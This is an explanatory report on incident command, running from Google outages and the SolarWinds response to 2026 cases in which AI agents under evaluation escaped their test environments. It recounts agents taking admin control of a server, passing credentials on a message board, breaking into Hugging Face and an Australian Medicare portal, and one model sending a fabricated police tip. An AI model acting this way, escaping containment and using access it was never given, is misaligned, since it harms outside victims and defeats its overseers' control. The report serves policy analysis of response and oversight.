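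Google was stricter about handovers. An outgoing commander had to say "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stay on the call until the other person agreed. Google also needed rules for deciding when an incident had begun, because a software fault can be much harder to recognize than a fire. Under the earlier book's rules, responders declared an incident if they needed a second team, if customers could see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated work had not solved it.

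In 2017 a team working on Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, handled an outage without declaring an incident. On May 22 an engineer noticed that the speakers were requesting certain files 48 times a day instead of once. The team raised the limit on requests and continued to release the faulty software. On the weekend of June 3, half of users' requests failed. Thirteen days after the first warning, on June 4, the team ended the outage by raising the limit again.

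### An outage in Europe

In another case published by Google, Zara, an engineer in London, received an alert at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time that attempts to create new clusters, the groups of machines on which customers run programs, were failing. She confirmed that the fault affected customers, declared an incident at 7:06 and became its commander by default. For the next two hours, she and a few colleagues mostly investigated separately. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined the chat channel, but they had not found the cause or a way to limit the damage.

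Zara then handed command to Il-Seong, a more experienced colleague who had just arrived at work in Seattle. He made her operations lead and appointed a communications lead, who emailed several groups of developers to ask for experts. A security engineer responded and noticed that a program required for approving new machines would not start. Its image, the packaged copy from which it runs, seemed to be corrupt, which gave the team a plausible cause by 9:56.

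The team thought the bad image came from Docker Hub, a public library that another company runs. Il-Seong assigned people to two possible fixes: getting Docker to repair the image, or rebuilding Google's software to fetch it from Google's own store. The rebuild was 90 percent done when the engineers found a second place that needed the change and had to start again. Meanwhile, an engineer named Tugay was trying a simpler way to switch to Google's store and discovered that the system was already using it, which meant the corrupt copy was Google's own. An engineer responsible for the store deleted it at 11:59, and the errors had stopped by 12:11.

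Google says the failure lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, so it presumably began more than an hour before the first alert. In its review, Google criticizes the lack of a formal structure early on. The new structure probably helped, since the team made little progress between 6:41 and 9:10 but found a plausible cause within the next 46 minutes. But Il-Seong's arrival also brought in more people, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better organization and how much from extra expertise.

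The team was well organized but still spent the next two hours on the wrong theory. Google concluded in its review that rolling back every image to an earlier working version would have ended the outage by 10 a.m., but the team had no quick way to do that. Google also believes that managed incidents end sooner, though neither chapter gives figures to support this.

The same book describes how PagerDuty, a company that sells tools for handling outages, practices its version of ICS in weekly exercises. Weekly practice is much closer to the daily use that ICS's designers wanted than a course every few years. During an incident in October 2017 that lasted more than ten hours, the company changed commanders every four hours so people could rest.

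### One chain of authority

Google's commanders also have the advantage that everyone they need usually works for the same company. A county fire chief could not gain this through practice. Il-Seong's incident drew in on-call engineers from six teams, none of which could claim separate jurisdiction over its servers. If the corrupt image really had been at Docker, he could only have asked Docker to repair it.

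A single employer can also decide which of several incidents matters most. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) describes a company role modeled on the area commander in ICS. This person decides, for example, whether a scarce expert should stay on one incident or move to another, and refers the decision to executives when necessary. Because the company bears the losses from both incidents, it can deliberately accept a worse result on one to get a better result on the other. Two separate companies don't have this reason to make the trade, since one would have to give up its expert for the other's benefit.

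### The presidential directive of 2016

The US government has to work with companies that it mostly cannot command. In July 2016 President Obama set out how it should do this in *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41). The directive defines a significant cyber incident as one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

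PPD-41 divides the federal work into three parts. The FBI leads threat response, which includes collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and disrupting the attack. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and finding others at risk. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence support, which includes analyzing what the government knows and what it is missing.

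Oklahoma City's fire chief and the FBI had to agree on a similar division of work within hours of the 1995 bombing. PPD-41 sets much of that division in advance, but doesn't give any agency's work priority. The three lines of effort run at the same time, and agencies must balance the investigation against the victim's need to recover.

For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The National Security Council's committees can order one, two participating agencies can request one, and some attacks on critical infrastructure require one. The group may include state governments, foreign partners and companies. Unlike the unified command its name resembles, it has no operations chief to carry out a joint plan. Every agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agencies' leaders agree otherwise. If members cannot settle a question, they can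 take it to the Cyber Response Group, a committee led from the White House.

The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) retains some of ICS, requiring agencies to keep staff trained in NIMS and to practice for cyber incidents. The annex also covers when to restart a damaged system, a question that could cause serious arguments. If an incident affects several federal agencies, the agency that owns the system decides after the lead agencies and the White House budget office give it a written recommendation. When an incident affects a private company, the government typically takes no part in managing the effects on the business.

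The government also rates cyber incidents on a six-level scale. A high-level federal response begins at level 3, according to the Associated Press's *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016).

| Level | Color | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider effects |
| 2 | Yellow | May have wider effects |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on public safety, national security, the economy or other national interests |
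| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to critical infrastructure, government stability or lives |

The ratings depend heavily on what officials expect to happen. This is reasonable because a scale based only on damage already done would be little use for starting a response. But investigators may not yet know how many systems an intruder has entered.

### SolarWinds

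SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that intruders broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In February 2020 the intruders began putting malicious code into Orion's updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

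SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code, but that the intruders broke into fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among those broken into. A private cybersecurity firm discovered the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December.

On December 13, three days before the agencies announced their coordination group, CISA issued a binding order for civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion. The order made a sensible compromise between recovery and investigation. Agencies that could copy the evidence on a machine had to disconnect it but leave it running until they had done so, because switching it off would erase its working memory. Other agencies had to switch theirs off.

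CISA, the FBI and ODNI formed the group, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA). It met daily at first and then a few times a week. The FBI sent teams to collect evidence, while CISA published instructions and, on December 24, a free tool for finding suspicious activity in Microsoft's cloud services. In early January the agencies said the intruders were probably Russian. Companies also took part but were not formal members.

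That changed with the next attack, which Microsoft disclosed in March 2021. Intruders were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, putting about 400,000 customers at risk. A second coordination group included about ten companies as formal partners. It first met on March 16, thirteen days after CISA's emergency order to federal agencies.

Many of the affected servers belonged to private organizations, which CISA could advise but not order to act. Some servers still contained web shells, scripts that let an intruder control a machine remotely even after the owner has fixed the original flaw. On April 9 the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove web shells from victims' servers in the United States. The government needed a court's permission to do this, whereas a fire commander can send a crew onto a burning property without a warrant.

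Both groups had closed by April 19. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) cited a large increase in patching (installing fixes) and a fall in the number of victims. It also listed involving private partners at executive and working levels among the lessons for later responses. In June, CISA was still helping federal agencies remove the SolarWinds intruders from their networks.

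### What the reviews found

Officials from three of the four agencies told GAO that the groups had improved coordination, because regular meetings gave everyone one place to exchange information. Officials from three agencies also said companies had made the response more efficient. Companies helped the government see how far the SolarWinds attack had spread and how many Exchange customers had installed the fixes. GAO does not describe any dispute over who was in charge. That is a clear improvement on Katrina, though the agencies' work also gave them fewer occasions to interfere with each other.

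Sharing information outside the meetings was slow. Some of it was classified at different levels, and CISA had difficulty passing on what it received from law enforcement. Officials wanted a shared channel other than email. An ODNI official complained that people had to distribute information by hand when software could have done it.

Missing logs, the records of activity on a network, did more harm. Agencies need them to find out what an intruder did, and a coordination group that helps agencies share evidence can't recover logs that nobody kept. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On December 13, 2020, a 180-day log went back only to mid-June, so it missed the whole period when customers could download the infected updates. Eight of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their lessons said gaps in their logs or network monitoring had prevented a quick response.

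The government has been trying to fix this since August 2021, when the White House budget office set new logging requirements. In May 2026, Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026) reported another set, which focuses less on how much data agencies collect and more on whether they can use it to detect and respond to an attack.

All this is useful evidence of what went wrong, but weaker evidence that the groups worked. GAO relied largely on officials who had taken part, and nobody compared the response with one organized differently. Obama's annex called for a review each time a coordination group closed. The National Security Council reviewed the SolarWinds response but restricted access to the full results. Officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, even though that was where the government had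 tried its new arrangement with companies.

### A national plan still in draft

The annex also ordered a national plan for cyber incidents, which the government published in 2016. According to CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), a new version was due by the end of 2024, but CISA produced only a draft that December. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) carries a warning that it does not represent the government's final position.

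The draft keeps PPD-41's division of work and treats support for the affected organization as a fourth line of effort. SecurityWeek reports that it separates detection, when officials decide whether an incident is significant, from response. According to the draft, the country also needs more detailed plans for particular problems and groups, which CISA promises to develop.

Public comments closed on February 14, 2025. In late November 2026, almost two years after the deadline for the new plan, press reports still called the 2024 text a draft. The reports followed a Newsweek article about US plans for responding to a "black" cyberattack, the highest level on the scale. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the article, describes the 2016 plan and its unfinished revision, not a new secret plan as the phrase may suggest.

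The newspaper cites a 2018 warning from a federal advisory council that a huge power failure could disrupt water, telephones, transport, banks, fuel and health care. In 2022 CISA warned that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, communication problems and the loss of digital evidence. A coordination group that depends on email and video calls would have some of the same trouble that Louisiana's operations center had in 2005.

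Other parts of the system are also unfinished or changing. A 2022 law would require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule implementing it was still under White House review on November 11, so reports to CISA from outside the federal government remained voluntary. CISA's October 2026 strategy also gives lower priority to "all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. That moves away from preparing for every kind of emergency in the same way, though it need not mean abandoning NIMS.

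### What coordination can do without command

Even when companies own most of the systems and employ most of the experts, a federal coordination group can combine what its members know, publish one set of instructions, and stop agencies from asking the same victim the same questions. This works best when victims want to follow the government's advice, as most Exchange customers presumably wanted to install Microsoft's fix.

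It works less well when cooperating would hurt a company's business. A company may not want to report a break-in that could frighten its customers, or keep a factory offline while investigators copy data from its computers. In the oil-spill response, a federal officer had the final say over BP, but PPD-41 gives nobody similar power over a software company whose product has let intruders into thousands of networks. The government can use contracts, regulation or a court order, but it needs to arrange most of these before the emergency.

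The group also has no authority to divide private experts among victims. If an attack disables a bank and a water utility on the same day, and both want the same security firm, the firm decides where to send its people and may well choose the customer with the better contract. The group can only try to persuade the firm, whereas FIRESCOPE's agencies had agreed on a process for ranking fires and moving crews between them.

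SolarWinds was a fairly mild test of these limits. The intruders had been inside some networks for months and mainly wanted to steal information, so a few days' delay usually meant more stolen files rather than a failed power grid. GAO noted that the same access would have allowed far more destructive attacks. A group that took 13 days to hold its first meeting, as the Exchange group did, would miss most of a level 5 emergency.

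## The AI incidents of 2026 and the federal guidance that followed

In several intrusions in 2026, AI developers accidentally let agents escape from tests and get into other organizations' computers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. The developers were best placed to stop these intrusions, because a developer can switch off its agents and hand over records of what they did, provided it knows they have escaped. Investigators could expect no such help from Russian intelligence after the SolarWinds intrusion.

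Two well-documented cases involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June, its AI agents accessed non-public data on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the breach | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | OpenAI, nearly two months later |
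| Who told whom | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI emailed the Australian government on September 10 |
| Who could order a stop | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | OpenAI, though by August there was probably nothing left to stop |
| Who spoke publicly first | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 | The Australian prime minister, in late September |

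### Two companies investigating the same break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped the environment and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test.

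Hugging Face caught the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

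OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's responders to one of the hacking tests. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The companies realized that they were probably investigating the same event only when they compared these details.

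The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate until about July 20, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. That fits OpenAI's account, apart from the customer inquiry of July 17. The inquiry may have been a missed chance, because OpenAI had repaired a break-in by its own agents on the same internal service less than two weeks earlier. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the server address by July 17. If it had, a question about it might have connected the two investigations three days sooner.

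After July 20 the companies seem to have worked together well. OpenAI (2026) says it contributed to Hugging Face's own review and gave the company special access to its models for defense. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's position was a little like BP's in 2010, since it had caused the accident and had knowledge the response needed. But the Coast Guard could overrule BP, while no public official had that power over OpenAI, so the arrangement depended on both companies' goodwill.

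### Warnings that did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. The agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** An alert led responders to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
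- **July 5:** After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The next day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the on-call responders had found it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The company had the information, but it did not reach the people who could have used it. New York's fire chiefs were in a similar position on September 11, when police helicopter crews could see the danger to the north tower, though in that case the information had to pass between two departments with different radios.

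The advice on June 27 is easier to defend than it looks now. The alert was about a port sweep, a search for open connections on a network, which people who have told a model to hack something will expect. They may not notice when the model goes beyond the test. An ICS safety officer could have stopped the test that day without proving that it would end badly, but only if the officer understood the alert.

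The response on July 19 was faster. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert, but by then agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and had gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing. OpenAI did not stop all work with the main model involved until July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

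Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has conceded that early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has promised rules on which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It also plans to clarify who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July. An incident commander would hold or delegate all of those powers, whereas OpenAI could still give each one to a different person.

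Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own evidence. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That excluded the sightings in May, the advice of June 27, the repairs of July 5 and the whole response after July 19. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about what the agents did. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of the response by its staff, whom an incident command system would have organized.

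### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

OpenAI discovered the Medicare case while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face breach. On June 18, during the evaluation of an unreleased model, its agents had got into a data portal run by Services Australia, which operates Medicare, and reached non-public statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said the agents accessed no personal health records.

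Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government emails and texts that show how slowly the news then traveled. OpenAI had logged the case by August 12, at least 29 days before it emailed a public inbox for tip-offs on September 10. The email came 84 days after the breach. Officials read it the next day, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

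Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the first delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but that he now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

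Waiting for facts before warning a victim can leave it too little time to save its records, a risk OpenAI could not see from its side. Before the SolarWinds breach, some US agencies kept network logs for 90 days. An agency with that policy would have had six days after OpenAI's email to save its records of the breach. Otherwise, they would have been gone before the news reached the prime minister's office. A one-line warning in August would have given the agency about five weeks.

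The choice of inbox was also a coordination failure, for which OpenAI was only partly responsible. A Southwestern Bell manager who wanted to help in Oklahoma City knew the fire chief and could call him. OpenAI apparently had no such contact for this kind of news, and Services Australia had no reason to expect the news. Sending the same email to a named security officer could have saved some of the nine days.

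Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in late September. OpenAI apologized days later and agreed to send Kwon to the committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to go. Kwon said the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. The government has set up a task force to investigate and is considering a law to make such reports mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

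### One developer, more than 100 organizations

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted outside their instructions. It was still looking for others, using about 7,000 specialized processors to search some 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few victims could afford such a search, and none had the data needed for it.

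Other developers had similar cases. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and no one detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has an interest in making the problem look large, but the delays are consistent with the Medicare case.

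Hugging Face did better because it had a security team that noticed the intruder. An organization that doesn't notice an intruder depends entirely on the developer to find the intrusion and report it. If OpenAI contacts each of the 100 organizations separately, none can tell whether the others have the same weakness. During the Exchange attack in 2021, the federal coordination group could at least see how many customers had installed the fix.

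### The practices of October 16

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate AI agents. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) According to ExecutiveGov, the practices build on NIST's existing advice for cyberattacks and carry out part of a July 2025 White House plan that asked NIST to include AI in established incident response.

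| Phase | Practices | Main advice to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what agents can reach, assess the risk and rehearse the response |
| Detect | 3–4 | Watch the agents, and test whether the monitoring works |
| Respond | 5–6 | Save the evidence and shut the activity down |
| Recover | 7 | Make sure containment works before restarting |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

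The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The rules can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. As the National Law Review explains, the law on cyberattacks treats a computer system as the target, while this definition treats the AI system as the source of the incident. The definition also covers events that are not cyberattacks, such as an agent moving machinery or making payments without authority.

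"Uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them into a hospital's network, the agencies do not count those instructions as the cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for a developer investigating what went wrong in training, but the hospital has the same problem in either case, and responders may not know the cause for days. On July 16 Hugging Face did not know whose agent it had caught. ICS avoids this difficulty because a fire commander uses the same organization whether arson or lightning started the fire.

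#### Readiness and the order to stop

To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend a severity scale, drills, a channel for outside reports, and independent auditors. They also say a developer should assess the risks before a run and start only if senior leaders find them acceptable. These measures are sensible, and the severity scale could have helped in June, when on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar alert. But OpenAI's staff would not have learned whom to call in Canberra from drills held only within the company.

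The advice on stopping goes further than OpenAI's practice in June. Developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitoring that fails or is tampered with. They should stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and check whether those were involved. The first decision then follows a rule written in advance instead of depending on a tired engineer. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless tests and delay a developer's work, but that is less serious than the false alarms at the Pentagon, which interrupted a search for survivors.

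Shutting down quickly can conflict with saving evidence, as it did for owners of SolarWinds software. The agencies want developers to keep the model, its test environment and tamper-resistant logs to the extent that investigators need them. They also recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the one under investigation cross-check them.

#### Restarting

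Before agents run again, the developer should rebuild from clean copies, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record the decision and the remaining risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders must be satisfied before a restart as well as before a first run.

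OpenAI's restart on July 7 is a useful test of this advice. Its responders had blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, so a replay of that attack might well have failed, as intended. But the agents found another route within a day. Replaying an attack is useful for confirming that a developer has closed a known hole, but these agents were good at finding new ones.

Requiring approval from senior leaders has a different weakness, which is that they can weigh only what they are told. If they had reviewed the July 7 restart with the information the response leaders had, they would not have heard about the message board. They might reasonably have kept the tests switched off if they had known that agents in separate tests were passing each other passwords. The approval rule therefore needs the escalation procedure that OpenAI has since promised.

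#### Reporting

Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, even if the agents used a system only to reach another target. They should share timelines and transcripts with those organizations' responders. They must also meet any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement. The agencies ask them to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the AI centers at NIST and the NSA.

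Under the guidance, the right people get the right information, but the developer decides how quickly. The agencies want public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate. OpenAI could have argued in August that notifying Australia was not yet feasible because, by Kwon's account, the company still lacked facts. A fixed deadline, such as three days after the first log entry, would have ended that argument by mid-August.

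Lawyers may also slow things down. The *National Law Review* article, by authors at a law firm, advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep the results confidential in court. OpenAI's outside experts on the Hugging Face breach worked for OpenAI's lawyers. A company can protect some documents and still share a timeline with a victim, but its lawyers will want to review the timeline first.

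The Mitiga co-founder complains that the agencies wrote for organizations that train and test agents, when none of the outside victims he counts was doing either at the time. His complaint is fair, though it was reasonable to start with developers, since only they can stop an agent at its source. The *National Law Review* article predicts that courts, insurers and business partners will come to use the voluntary practices as the standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If that happens, developers will have a strong incentive to follow them, but victims will still have no guidance on whom to call or what they can ask for.

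### NIST's longer program

The October practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST's broader plans are in its Internal Report 8621, which summarizes a workshop held on May 14, two months before the Hugging Face breach, with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction.

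MeriTalk reports that NIST may split its main guide to incident response in the same way, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The Hugging Face breach would belong in both, because an AI system malfunctioned and another company suffered a cyberattack. If the advice in the two parts differed, OpenAI's team might follow one part while Hugging Face's followed the other.

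Participants anticipated several of the summer's problems. They warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people could respond, and they wanted the companies involved to have clearer responsibilities. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they also discussed how an agent with access to many connected services can keep operating after responders isolate one machine. Their suggestions included consistent terms, common report formats, exercises based on agent failures, and contracts that specify who must notify whom.

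California's fire chiefs would have recognized much of that list in 1972. FIRESCOPE also began with common terms, and took four years to agree on them formally. NIST plans a standing community of interest and a task group of organizations that develop or evaluate advanced agents, so the people who will have to use the terms can help choose them. It has set no deadlines for this work.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. OpenAI's email to Australia contained what an incident report would, but it went to an inbox for tips.

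### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, along with how industry and government respond to reports. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. As an example, Clayton cited Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack government or private websites.

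He also said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, fix its systems and prevent a repeat. The Coast Guard does much the same with an oil company after a spill, but a law gives it the authority to do so. Clayton was building on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in late September. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate, but a court probably could not have enforced those commitments against a developer that refused.

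Mandatory reporting would address the worst part of the Medicare case, the 29 days or more when OpenAI knew and Australia did not. It would not shorten the 55 days or so before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. An American rule might not help a foreign government unless it required companies to notify victims abroad or the US government passed the reports on.

### No commander and no lead agency

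None of the three efforts appears to put anyone in charge of an AI emergency. The *National Law Review* article, which goes through the October practices one by one, mentions no incident commander, unified command or lead agency. The MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov accounts of Internal Report 8621 don't mention any either. The Super Intelligence Force may recommend such a role, but for now its job is to advise the president, and Clayton has spoken mainly about reporting and responsibility.

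The October practices tell a developer whom to inform. After a serious breach in the United States, the developer might contact the victims, CISA, the FBI and the AI centers at NIST and the NSA. But the practices don't make any of them responsible for combining what they know into a single plan.

Suppose one developer's agents break into the systems of a hospital group, a bank and a state tax office on the same night. All three want to talk to the developer's engineers. The FBI wants the test environment left unchanged, and the hospital wants every agent switched off immediately. Under the October practices, the developer would have to settle these competing demands itself while its lawyers worried about lawsuits. If the event counted as a significant cyber incident, the 2016 directive would at least divide the federal work among agencies that have practiced it. If the agents had moved money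 or machinery without breaking into anything, it is unclear whether the directive would apply.

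## Could a common command framework for AI emergencies work?

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the voluntary advice NIST, NSA and CISA issued on October 16, 2026, still leaves a developer to settle competing demands by itself. An obvious remedy is an organization that developers, victims and governments would all recognize, but none of the main proposals is built around one. Some cover when to report an incident, others cover how a single company should respond, and an Australian one mostly covers whom the government should call.

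### What the proposals cover

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives government the largest role. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help people without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modeled these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological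 research.

The regime covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the Medicare breach, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for models they use internally, and after the incidents of 2026 that extension looks necessary.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need a response from more than one government. Three kinds of event would trigger an international response immediately: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. For anything else, officials would ask how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be reversed. They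 would also group incidents with a common cause, so 100 minor intrusions by one developer's agents could count as one serious event.

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* why some triggers cannot depend on proof of harm. A developer may know that someone stole its model but not what the thief did next. Yet most reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, begin only after actual harm.

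Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and found that five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. One of the alerts concerned an autonomous agent in the "loss of control" category, so responders would need a precise rule for deciding when a developer has lost control.

In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases from prevention to recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on them by making developers commit in advance to particular safeguards for each dangerous capability a model might reach. It compares this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The safeguards should make emergencies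 rarer, but a company whose AI agents had already broken into a hospital would also need a plan for responding.

Other frameworks cover how a single organization responds. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) says a company should be able to see what its AI is doing and contain one part of it without stopping the rest. A company that can stop the system but cannot see the cause of a problem may shut down far more than it needs to.

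*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes an incident commander. In its sample division of duties, the commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for external communications and need only consult the commander. Under this division, a commander at OpenAI could have switched off the agents that reached Medicare but could not have decided alone to warn Australia. The coalition tells companies to adapt the sample, so they could easily change this.

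In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors write that Australia organizes its crisis plans by type of hazard, and none of the types fits AI well. The closest is the cyber plan, which covers damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and data. A chatbot could explain how to make a biological weapon without doing any of that damage. Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI plan that settles in advance who can restrict a model or roll back a service, and that introduces officials to the developers, data center operators and safety experts they would need.

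The table adds the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Reporting deadline | Roles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | An event that weakens the developer's national security case | Immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovery | The developer reports, and a government agency coordinates | The agency, which can also order later improvements |
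| Gomez and colleagues | Eight criteria, with immediate escalation for three kinds of event | None among the criteria | None among the criteria | The criteria sort incidents but do not choose a leader |
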